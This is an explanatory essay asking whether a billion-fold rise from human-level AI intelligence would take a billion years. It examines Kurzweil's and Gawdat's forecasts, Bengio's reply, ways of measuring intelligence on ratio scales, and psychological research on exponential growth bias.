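# Would it take a billion years to go from human-level AI to a billion times human-level intelligence?

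## Where does the question come from, and what does it assume?

Human-level AI is an artificial intelligence system that can do roughly all the intellectual work a capable person can do. Writers define it differently. AISafety.info, a website that introduces the risks of AI, uses the term "artificial general intelligence" for a system that has the same kind of general reasoning as people and can do all the same jobs, except perhaps those that need a body. Superintelligence is the level beyond that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in 2014, and *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* gives his meaning as systems "vastly smarter than human experts in virtually all respects".

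Neither definition contains a number. The number comes from futurists, some of whom have predicted since 2005 that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence by a factor of a billion around the middle of this century. People may naturally assume that such a large increase must take a correspondingly long time. If machines need about a year to gain one more "human's worth" of intelligence, then reaching a billion times human intelligence seems to require about a billion years.

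### Adding and doubling

That answer is correct if progress is linear, meaning that ability grows by the same amount every year. Suppose a human-level system has an ability of 1 and progress adds 1 each year. Ability reaches 2 after one year, 3 after two, and 1,000,000,000 after 999,999,999 years.

A quantity that grows exponentially grows by the same factor in every period, and the time it takes to double is its doubling time. Thirty doublings multiply it by 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, which is slightly more than a billion. If the doubling time is one year, growing by a factor of a billion takes about thirty years.

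| Years after human level | Adding 1 each year | Doubling each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 31 | 1,073,741,824 |

After one year the two columns are the same, so someone with only that year's data could not tell which kind of growth was under way.

The yearly amount in the linear calculation is arbitrary. At a thousand human levels a year, the wait would be a million years. The more important assumption is that the amount never changes, which is odd for machines that can think. At one level a year, the system would double its ability in the first year but improve by only one part in a billion in the last, even though by then it would be almost a billion times as capable as at the start and should be able to help with the research. Progress could still be linear if each step became harder at exactly the rate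 the machines improved, but that would need a separate argument, beyond the fact that a billion is a large number.

Doubling is an assumption too. A process that doubles once a century needs three thousand years for the same climb, and a process that stops doubling after the tenth round never finishes it. (For thirty doublings to fill a billion years, each would have to last about 33 million years.)

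### Kurzweil's billion

The billion-fold figure goes back to the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) uses the word "Singularity" for a future period in which technology changes so fast that human life is never the same again. In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil dated the Singularity to 2045 and described the nonbiological intelligence created that year as "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

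He got there by counting computations per second. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* is a reconstruction of the argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, and with the multiplications filled in it runs like this:

1. One human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ computations per second (a 1 followed by 16 zeros). Ten billion brains, a rounded-up human race, do 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
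3. By then the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing. That is a trillion dollars, or a billion lots of $1,000.
4. A billion lots of 10¹⁷ make 10²⁶. One year's new hardware therefore equals all living human brains together.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ computations per second. A trillion dollars buys a billion times that, so one year's new hardware equals the human race a billion times over.

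The figure of a billion thus depends partly on the budget chosen. Once $1,000 buys as much computing as all human brains combined, a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much, because it is a billion times as much money. A budget of $100 billion would have given a figure of a hundred million.

More importantly, Kurzweil was comparing a year's worldwide production of computers with the entire human race. His calculation doesn't involve any single machine mind a billion times as intelligent as one person. That year's output, in the 2040s, would be 10¹⁹ times that of one brain. By his numbers, a year's new hardware would pass a billion times *one* brain in the early 2030s at the latest, more than a decade before his Singularity.

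AI Impacts found several gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He counted the computers made in a year when he wanted the total in use, though the two are probably close if hardware lasts only a few years. More seriously, if the machines built each year already match the whole human race in the early 2030s, it is hard to see why the great disruption would come only in the mid-2040s. AI Impacts allowed that his threshold, a factor of a billion, might serve as an upper bound, by which point something drastic should already have happened.

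Kurzweil agreed that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, a field in which he also saw exponential progress. But as AI Impacts pointed out, he never put that progress on the same timeline as the hardware. His calculation gives a ratio between two amounts of computing. Treating it as a ratio between two intelligences requires the further assumption that intelligence grows exponentially whenever computing does. The billion-year calculation makes the opposite mistake by assuming that growth must be linear.

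The timetable also requires computing power to double faster than once a year. Kurzweil expected the computations per second available for $1,000 to rise a billion-fold, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, which leaves five or six months for each doubling. (Elsewhere he gave a higher starting point, about 10¹⁹ in 2030, which stretches the doubling time to roughly eight months.) He expected faster doubling because, as the appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, recounts, the doubling time in his data had shrunk from three years early in the twentieth century to one year by the time of the book. In the interview *Kurzweil, Ray*, he estimated that this acceleration would bring a billion-fold gain in 25 years, instead of the 30 that steady yearly doubling would take. The appendix also gives a later date than the main text, with $1,000 buying the computing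 capacity of the human race only around 2049.

Kurzweil's wording has shifted over the years. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes him as saying that humans will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by that year by merging with machines. The billion now described intelligence rather than the yearly output of the computer industry. He still expected human-level AI in 2029, which left sixteen years to go from human level to a billion-fold. Penguin, which published his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, advertised a "millionfold" enhancement, again by 2045. The factor had shrunk by a thousand, or about ten doublings, while the date stayed the same, so the exact number deserves little weight.

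### Gawdat's version, and Bengio's reply

The claim reached a wider public through Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. In 2021 he published *Scary Smart*, a book warning about AI. Thought Economics introduced an interview with him by stating without qualification that AI will be a billion times more intelligent than humans by 2049. He told the journalist Hugo Rifkind that AI would magnify humanity "a millionfold. A billionfold." Those two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, so he was probably not reporting the result of a calculation.

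Much of this looks like Kurzweil's argument without the hardware. The year 2049 also appears in Kurzweil's appendix, which may be coincidence. The Montreal newspaper *La Presse* credited Gawdat with saying that the coming century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. Kurzweil had already written almost the same thing in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which is less likely to be coincidence. Computations per second can at least be counted, so by leaving them out Gawdat removed the one part of the argument that anyone could check. In the same Thought Economics interview, he conceded that "we don't really know what intelligence is", which makes it hard to justify predicting a multiple of it.

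*La Presse* ran its article on 23 January 2022, and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning (the method behind today's leading AI systems), replied on his blog. The reply evidently dates from early that year, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bengio wrote in *Superintelligence* that AI researchers had no consensus about the pace of future advances and that such predictions had no scientific basis. He argued that research can stall on one problem for decades or leap ahead after a breakthrough, and that the more precise such a forecast looks, the warier one should be of it. He also dismissed Gawdat as a former office manager at Google, which understates Gawdat's job and has no bearing on whether the forecast is right.

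Even then, Bengio saw no reason why people could not build AI at least as intelligent as themselves. He was confident that they could go further, since machines would have more memory and data and could avoid some human biases. But he doubted that machines could become "wildly" more intelligent, because many computational problems run into an exponential wall of difficulty, where the work multiplies each time the problem gets slightly bigger. Suppose that each added element doubles the work. A billion is about thirty doublings, which makes a billionfold gain in computing power look close if power keeps doubling, but that gain would let a machine handle only about thirty more elements.

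This is a good objection to reading the billion as a measure of what a machine could achieve, but a weaker one to the idea of rapid progress. Bengio has since changed his view on rapid progress, and in 2026 he co-signed a paper that treats a rapid acceleration of AI research as a serious possibility.

### The case for a short road

An introductory article by AISafety.info takes the opposite view. It starts from a milder form of the same intuition, that AI might need centuries to become vastly smarter than people, and gives several reasons to doubt it.

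The first reason to expect rapid progress beyond human level is money. Investment, hardware quality and software efficiency are all growing exponentially, and a system that could replace human workers would bring returns on the scale of the whole economy, so people should put enormous effort into the next step. Another reason is that the gap between an ordinary person and a genius may be a small part of the range of possible intelligence, in which case machines would have no particular reason to stall at human level. In chess and Go, it took only years to get from programs that equalled the best players to programs that no longer benefited from human input. A new idea might also cause a sudden jump in progress, as the atomic bomb did in explosive power. The reason AISafety.info gives most weight is that AI systems will do more and more of the work of improving AI, creating a feedback loop.

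These reasons are not equally strong. The board games show what can happen after a program has reached the top of the human range, in a domain with fixed rules and a clear winner. They are weaker evidence about how quickly machines cross that range. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* found that in most of the fields it considered, machines took decades to get from below human skill to above it. The clearest exceptions were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. The feedback argument matters most if it holds, because it directly challenges the assumption of a constant yearly gain. If better machines speed up the making of better machines, there is no reason to expect each year's gain to be the same. It is uncertain how strong the feedback would be. AISafety.info does not claim to know how long the step to superintelligence would take, only that even the more gradual scenarios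 under discussion run over "years, not centuries".

That claim is about superintelligence, though, which could fall far short of a billion times human-level intelligence. A system that outclassed every expert in every field would qualify even if, by some reasonable measure, it were only ten or a hundred times as capable as a person. So AISafety.info could be right about the timescale and Bengio right to doubt the word "wildly". In that case, machines would become superintelligent quickly but never get near a billion times human level.

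Estimating the number of years requires a quantity to measure, such that a machine could have a billion times as much of it as a person. It also requires a rule for how fast that quantity grows at each level. Finally, the estimate must account for any limit, because if growth stops at a factor of a thousand, a machine will never reach a factor of a billion. The billion-year calculation uses an undefined "human level" as its measure, assumes a constant yearly gain, and sets no limit. Kurzweil measured computations per second and assumed that their growth accelerates.

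## What could "a billion times human-level intelligence" mean?

Finishing third in a race doesn't make a runner three times slower than the winner. Finishing places give an order and nothing more, whereas "a billion times as intelligent" requires a stricter kind of number. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by what people may do with the numbers on them, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) draws on his scheme in comparing machines with people. Three of his types matter here:

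- An ordinal scale gives only an order. Researchers can rank system A above B and B above C, which also puts A above C, but the gaps between them have no size.
- An interval scale gives the gaps a size but has an arbitrary zero. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and the ratio has changed from 2 to 1.36.
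- A ratio scale has a true zero, at which nothing of the quantity is left. Metres, seconds and kelvin all work this way. Changing the unit multiplies every value by the same number, so something twice as long in metres is also twice as long in feet.

"Times" only has a meaning on a ratio scale, where zero means none of the thing being measured, and most ability scores are not on such a scale. Testers often use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from which questions somebody gets right. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes such a score as an interval scale, because its zero is arbitrary. For example, a system that scores 3 looks three times as able as one that scores 1. But the method allows the zero to be moved down by one, which changes the scores to 4 and 2, and then the first system looks only twice as able.

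IQ doesn't help define "a billion times human-level intelligence" either. Psychologists rank a person's test result against the population's, then map that rank onto a bell curve with an average of 100 and, on most tests, a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 means a result better than about 98% of people's, not 1.3 times the average person's intelligence. About one person in a billion, or roughly eight people alive today, would have an IQ of 190 or higher. An IQ of 100 billion, a billion times the average, would correspond to a rank in a population far too large to exist.

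*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that AI evaluation should aim for ratio scales. Psychologists can manage with differences between people because every human being has some ability, but a program may have none. The paper's own scales start from an absolute zero, but the ratings behind them are whole numbers from 0 to 5, which by themselves give only an order.

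*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) comes closer. Its test has language models continue sequences and rates each sequence by its complexity in bits relative to another language model, the reference model. If the resulting abilities form a ratio scale, changing the reference model should change only the unit. This roughly held for twelve examinees and three reference models. Abilities measured against one small model were about 1.46 times those measured against a larger one, with no clear offset. The paper presents this only as a check on whether a ratio scale is possible, and the result is less certain without the two weakest examinees.

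Even with a proven ratio scale, we would still have to decide which quantity to multiply. Because of Bengio's exponential wall, an examinee that searches blindly through possible programs can handle only about thirty more bits of complexity with a billion times the searching power. Someone could call that a billion-fold gain in searching power or a thirty-bit gain in complexity.

### Speed, copies and quality

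Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many minds that together far outperform any existing group. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better.

The phrase could refer to speed, which is easy to quantify. A mind running a billion times faster than a person's would get through about 32 years of thinking in one second, and a billion years of thinking in one year. It would still have to wait for the outside world. During a laboratory experiment that takes a day, it would get through 2.7 million years of thinking.

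*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a rough estimate of how fast a machine could think on existing hardware. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If each neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a machine would still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. The estimate covers the information a spike carries but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, which the supplement argues is unlikely to need many more sequential steps. It also mentions speeds "millions or billions" of times human as physically possible. By its own numbers, today's transistors couldn't reach a billion times human speed, because even one switch per spike would give a ratio only in the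 tens of millions.

More thinking time isn't the same as better thinking. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter observed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that solving a hard problem might not take much intelligence if there is enough time, because trying a vast number of solutions may eventually work.

The number of copies is just as easy to count. A billion copies of a human-level system would make a workforce about an eighth the size of the world's population. Kurzweil's billion was also a measure of total quantity, expressed as a multiple of the whole human race. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) treats the total amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by software efficiency. He argues that growth in this total is a "labour explosion", and that an actual intelligence explosion still has to be modelled.

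A billion workers will also produce less than a billion times the results of one. They duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so doubling a research staff usually less than doubles its progress. If each doubling of the staff raised progress by only about 40%, a billion researchers would achieve about 32,000 times as much as one.

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. It covers more than the number of workers, because developers can also use it to train better systems. If computing power grew a hundred-thousand-fold and software efficiency grew ten-thousand-fold, effective compute would grow a billion-fold. But Ord doubted that even unlimited effective compute would produce a system that excels at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and performance may level off where no such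 check exists. A system could therefore have a billion times the effective compute of an earlier one and still do some intellectual work worse than a person.

Most people probably mean quality when they say "more intelligent", but quality has no unit, and there might not be one to find. *The Archimedean trap* (2020) starts from a basic property of the real numbers: steps of any fixed size, however small, eventually pass any given number. If no series of substantial improvements to one kind of mind, however long, ever matched another kind, real numbers couldn't faithfully represent all those differences, and a better test wouldn't make "a billion times" meaningful. Nobody has shown that minds differ in this way.

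### Linear or exponential? The case of chess

Chess has what general intelligence lacks, a contest with a clear result. Players' strength appears as an Elo rating, and Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity. In the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Elo takes the logarithm and rescales it, so that every 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

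odds of winning = 10^(rating difference ÷ 400)

| Rating advantage | Odds of winning, leaving draws aside |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 120 | about 2 to 1 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 2,400 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 3,600 | 1,000,000,000 to 1 |

A billion-fold gain in strength is thus 3,600 points. A weak amateur might have a rating of 1,000, and the best players have about 2,800. That gap of 1,800 points is half of those 3,600 points, and it makes the best players about 32,000 times as strong as the amateur.

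Suppose a program's rating rises by 50 points every year. After 72 years it has gained 3,600 points. Its odds of beating a fixed opponent have doubled about every two and a half years, and are now a billion times what they were. So linear improvement on one scale can be a billionfold improvement on another within a human lifetime.

Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and some papers contrast this with exponential progress elsewhere. Ord replied that the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of winning, and that it is unclear which description is better. He argued that the same problem applies to measures of AI progress in general. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. There is often no agreement on which of the two is the natural measure of ability, and there may be no right answer.

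The choice of scale doesn't affect the date when a program reaches a given standard of play, only whether we call it "3,600 points better" or "a billion times stronger". Ord also found that if either A or its logarithm passes every finite level before some fixed date, so does the other. The same holds for any two measures as long as neither can grow without limit while the other stays finite.

### Time horizons and "5,000 times more capable"

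A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, produces the best-known figures. Hours have a true zero, so a time horizon can meaningfully be multiplied by a billion. A one-hour horizon would become a billion hours, which is 500,000 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year, or ten years of work for a staff of 50,000.

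Such a system would be remarkable, but it is less clear how much more intelligent it would be, because the time horizon is close to what engineers call the mean time between failures. Suppose that a system makes ruinous mistakes at a constant average rate and completes half of all one-hour tasks. To raise its 50% horizon a billion-fold, that rate has to fall to a billionth of its original value. The system then completes about 99.99999993% of one-hour tasks, so the share it completes has roughly doubled while its time horizon has grown by a factor of a billion.

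Ord considered the extreme case of an infinite horizon, which would mean perfect reliability, at any length, on the kind of routine professional computer work that METR tests. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and other systems might solve harder computer problems with much less computing power. METR's longest tasks take humans 16 hours, so its current tests also can't establish horizons much beyond that.

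In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) use this measure to project that, if current trends continue, AI will be roughly 5,000 times "more capable" by 2030 than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 200 times more capable than GPT-5, from 2025. They extended the trend in 80% time horizons, which doubled about every seven months in their data. A factor of 5,000 is a little over twelve doublings, and would turn each minute of GPT-4's horizon into about 83 hours, or two working weeks. They caution that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

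The same paper also cites a framework that scores AI systems across ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. By that measure, GPT-5 is about twice as capable as GPT-4, but by the time-horizon trend it is 25 times as capable (5,000 divided by 200). Because the framework's scores stop at 100%, no future system could score more than 3.7 times as high as GPT-4. The forecast of 5,000 may be reasonable for the length of tasks, but it doesn't justify treating "longer tasks" as "more capable".

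### Two attempts at a formal definition

Legg and Hutter tried to put all agents, human or machine, on one scale. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment can be any game, puzzle or situation that a computer program could generate. An agent's score is a weighted sum of its results in all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

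Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which by construction lies between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always makes the best choice given what it has seen and that no real computer could run. This ceiling rules out a billion-fold gain if people score above one billionth. Legg and Hutter didn't know the human score, but a person who earns the full reward in just one environment with a 29-bit program already scores at least 2⁻²⁹, or about one part in 537 million. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments,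 so the ceiling probably excludes a factor of a billion on most reasonable choices of reference computer.

Machines may still be able to get far beyond people. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A machine could therefore learn to master environments that baffle every human, and its score would barely rise.

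The scale's zero is also a matter of convention, and moving it changes the ratios between scores, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the ratios between temperatures. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a way of choosing the weights so that an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2. Since the maximum score is 1, no agent could then be more than twice as intelligent as a random one. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) allows environments to punish as well as reward. With a suitable reference computer, agents that ignore rewards then score 0, and agents that attract punishment score below 0.

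The choice of reference computer can be an even bigger problem. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed weights dominated by an environment that gives zero reward forever to any agent that departs from one chosen course of behaviour. AIXI then scores close to the minimum, while the chosen behaviour, however foolish, can score close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". With weights like these, a person could score below a billionth, and the ceiling would no longer rule out a score a billion times higher. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple reference computers would matter little for highly intelligent machines, but nobody has found one that is the natural choice.

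The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejected the idea of a single absolute scale. For him, high skill is not high intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Intelligence is how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. Without the technical detail, each task contributes:

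skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the system must still work out for itself after training. The formula averages over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to those people value.

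A billion times human intelligence would then mean, roughly, reaching the same skill from a billionth of the information. Chollet's conditions for a fair comparison make that hard to achieve. The two systems must be able to learn the same tasks, aim for the same fixed level of skill, and start with similar priors. Suppose innate knowledge supplies 1% of the information a task requires and a person learns the other 99% from experience. A machine with the same priors that needed no experience would score only a hundred times higher, if skill and generalization difficulty are equal. Because the level of skill is fixed, a machine also can't raise its score by going beyond what people can do.

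Legg and Hutter had deliberately left efficiency out of their definition. They argued that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Kurzweil, like Chollet, includes efficiency. Legg and Hutter quote his definition from 2000, in which intelligence is the ability to use limited resources optimally to achieve goals. By that definition, a billion times more computers wouldn't add any intelligence by themselves, which is hard to reconcile with his own billion-fold forecast. Chollet didn't claim to have the one true definition, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a response written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that.

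### Which readings have an answer?

The question of how long a billion-fold rise would take has a definite answer for speed, number of copies and effective compute, because each has a true zero, can be counted or at least estimated, and has no upper limit built into its definition. Effective compute is the most useful of the three, since it combines gains in hardware and software. But it is a resource, so using it to date a billion-fold rise in intelligence would also require showing how intelligence depends on effective compute.

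Odds of winning and time horizons also give definite answers, but each covers only one game or one kind of work. Nobody can predict when a machine will reach a billion times human quality, because nobody can tell what that would be. It makes more sense to ask when a machine will achieve something specific, such as doing in a day what a large research institute does in a year, because that date doesn't depend on how anyone measures intelligence.

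Every reading also requires a value for "human level", and people's abilities vary. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* notes that even large international school tests underrepresent the world's variety of education, which can distort claims that a machine has reached human level. An error in this value matters much less if progress is exponential than if it is linear. If the true human level is ten times higher than researchers assumed, a quantity that doubles every year reaches a billion times that level a little over three years later than expected, while one that grows by the same amount every year takes ten billion years instead of one billion.

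## Why do people expect a large factor to take a proportionally long time?

People who estimate exponential growth by intuition usually guess much too low. Psychologists have studied this error, called exponential growth bias, since the 1970s. It should also distort estimates of waiting times, because someone who underestimates growth by any given date will expect a billion-fold rise to take longer than it would.

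The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment on the bias in 1975. They showed people a pollution index for the years 1970 to 1974, with the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be in 1979. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so at that rate the index would reach about 22,000. Adding the last yearly rise, 93, another five times gives 613. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants guessed less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it.

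That answer is only correct if the growth continues. Nobody can be sure from five numbers that it will, and most real growth of this kind eventually slows down, so a participant who guessed 5,000 may have been thinking sensibly about pollution. But this can't explain all the later results, because some experimenters told people the growth rate and others compared the guesses with what actually happened.

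Wagenaar and his colleague Han Timmers also looked for ways to reduce these errors. Giving people more data points didn't help, as they reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978). Showing people the inverse of a growing quantity worked better. As a population grows, for example, the amount of land per person shrinks. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people made considerably smaller errors with falling series than with rising ones, although only about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave the mathematically expected answer.

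### Savings and debts

The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman brought the bias into household finance in 2009, describing it as a "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". They found that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less. One would expect this, because people who underestimate compound interest underestimate both the cost of debt and the return on savings. But this is a correlation, and something else about those households may explain part of it.

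In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over forty years. At 7% interest, $1,000 grows to about $15,000 in that time. Someone who assumes it earns the same $70 every year expects $3,800.

### Guessing the course of an epidemic

COVID-19 cases were growing roughly exponentially in March 2020, when Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, tested 334 people from 43 countries on an online platform for small paid tasks. Participants saw three weekly counts of real cases from an unnamed country and predicted the next two. They could earn a small bonus for coming within 5% of the true number.

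In the early phase of the outbreak, the four countries in the experiment averaged 1,540 cases in the fourth week and 9,189 in the fifth. Participants' median predictions were 521 and 1,081. Banerjee and colleagues measured the error in logarithms, which is equivalent to counting doublings. By that measure, the median participant missed 42% of the growth up to the fourth week and 46% up to the fifth. Someone who misses 46% of the growth expects about 5.4 doublings when there are ten.

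The predictions curved upward, but they were closer to a straight line than to the real curve. In the early phase, the actual increase in the fifth week was 5.9 times the increase in the fourth. The median participant expected it to be about twice the fourth week's increase, and a straight line would have made the two increases equal. Living through an outbreak didn't seem to help. People in countries with at least 1,000 cases made larger errors than people in countries with fewer than 100, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

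Showing some participants, chosen at random, the case counts as plain numbers instead of a graph reduced the error. Other experiments suggest that the problem with graphs is their scale. On an ordinary scale, an exponential curve looks almost flat for a long time and then shoots up, but on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, it is a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), an experiment with 122 people, predictions from logarithmic graphs were close to the target, while those from ordinary graphs fell well short. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends precisely and with almost no bias.

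In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to guess the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. In a second experiment, a three-sentence reminder that cases were doubling every three days made the guesses more accurate.

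Participants in a third experiment were given the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them first estimated the number at four intermediate points, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who estimated only the final number. Both groups had all the information they needed, so the difference came from working through the doublings one at a time.

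The wording of the question also matters a lot. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 students at Swiss universities, none of them in mathematics, science or engineering, how many infections a country with 974 would have in 30 days. They told half the students that infections grew by 26% a day and the other half that infections doubled every three days, which is the same rate. The right answer is about a million. The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second.

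At a slower rate of 9% a day, or a doubling every eight days, the right answer was about 13,000. The median answer was 5,000 among students who knew the growth rate and 15,000, slightly too high, among those who knew the doubling time. So people don't always underestimate exponential growth. Ryan and Evers (2021) found that 23% of people's predictions of COVID-19 cases were too high and 77% were too low.

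Knowing about the bias may do little to prevent it. Most of the Swiss students guessed too low when growth was fast, yet at the end of the study more than 80% said that most other participants had guessed too low. Lammers and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people still showed the bias when they were paid for accuracy or had mathematical training, and in which those who knew least about exponential growth were especially confident in their wrong forecasts.

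### Is the bias large enough to produce a billion years?

Suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles every year, so that a billion-fold rise takes 30 years. Suppose also that people miss the same share of those thirty doublings as they missed in the experiments. They would then expect the rise to take this long:

| How people judge the growth | Share of doublings they expect | Expected wait |
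|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 100% | 30 years |
| Like the median Swiss student who knew the doubling time | 80% | 37 years |
| Like the median participant of Banerjee and colleagues, in the fifth week | 54% | 56 years |
| Like the median Swiss student who knew the growth rate | 39% | 76 years |
| As in Wagenaar's early experiments | under 20% | 150 years or more |
| By adding the same amount every year | none | a billion years |

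The Swiss rows use the faster epidemic, which had ten doublings. Errors might well be larger over thirty doublings, since participants in Banerjee and colleagues' study did worse in the fifth week than in the fourth. Even so, the gap between the last two rows is enormous. People who only underestimate the growth factor are wrong by decades or perhaps a century or two, nowhere near a billion years.

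A second model, which Schonger and Sele attribute to the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff, makes the same point more sharply. It treats a person's expectation as a blend of exponential and linear growth. For a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, the expected value after *t* years is:

α × 2^t + (1 − α) × (1 + t)

Here α is the weight a person gives to the correct, exponential answer. A person with α = 1 correctly predicts that a billion-fold rise takes 30 years, while one with α = 0 assumes linear growth and predicts a billion years. With α = 0.01, which is 99% linear, the prediction is still only 37 years, because after a few decades even a hundredth of the exponential term is much larger than the linear term. A person therefore predicts a billion years only if they leave out exponential growth completely.

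Some people seem to leave out compounding. Most of the savers in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* expected linear growth, and the average guesses that Lammers and colleagues collected were effectively linear. But all of these people had some information about growth over time. Someone who hears that machines will be a billion times more intelligent hears only a factor, with no curve or growth rate, and may fall back on a simpler rule, that a billion times as much should take a billion times as long.

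### The illusion of linearity

Dirk De Bock and colleagues, who study mathematics education in Belgium, call the overuse of this rule the "illusion of linearity". Their best-known problems are about area. If a farmer needs one day to fertilize a square field, how long does a square field with sides three times as long take? Most of the secondary-school pupils they tested on such problems answered in proportion, which here gives three days. The correct answer is nine days, because the larger field has nine times the area.

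The pupils could multiply, but they chose the wrong relationship. Proportional reasoning works for prices, recipes and journeys at a steady speed, and pupils practise it for years at school, so they apply it to problems that look similar. The difficulty may start earlier, as Banerjee and colleagues cite research that found that preschool children struggle to tell linear from nonlinear processes.

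This mistake resembles the billion-year inference more closely than exponential growth bias does, because in both cases people take a factor and apply it unchanged to a different quantity. Doing so gives too short a time for the field, because the work grows faster than the side, and too long a time for a quantity that keeps doubling, because the number of doublings grows much more slowly than the factor. None of these experiments asked about a billion-fold rise in intelligence, so this explanation rests on the similarity between the mistakes.

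### Do people underestimate AI?

In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), Nathan Meikle of the University of Kansas and Bryan Bonner of the University of Utah apply the idea of exponential growth bias to AI. They claim that this bias leads people to underestimate what AI will be able to do, and that people reject the unwelcome consequences of rapid progress even when they have predicted the rate of progress themselves.

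The evidence comes from two experiments with several hundred participants in the United States, described in the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. Participants answered questions about relations between humans and AI decades from now. For one question, they imagined that in 20 years AI systems equal humans in intelligence, then said how positive they felt about that future. Meikle attributed the second finding to motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one would like to be true. He argued that most people don't want machines to be smarter than humans, so they conclude that it won't happen.

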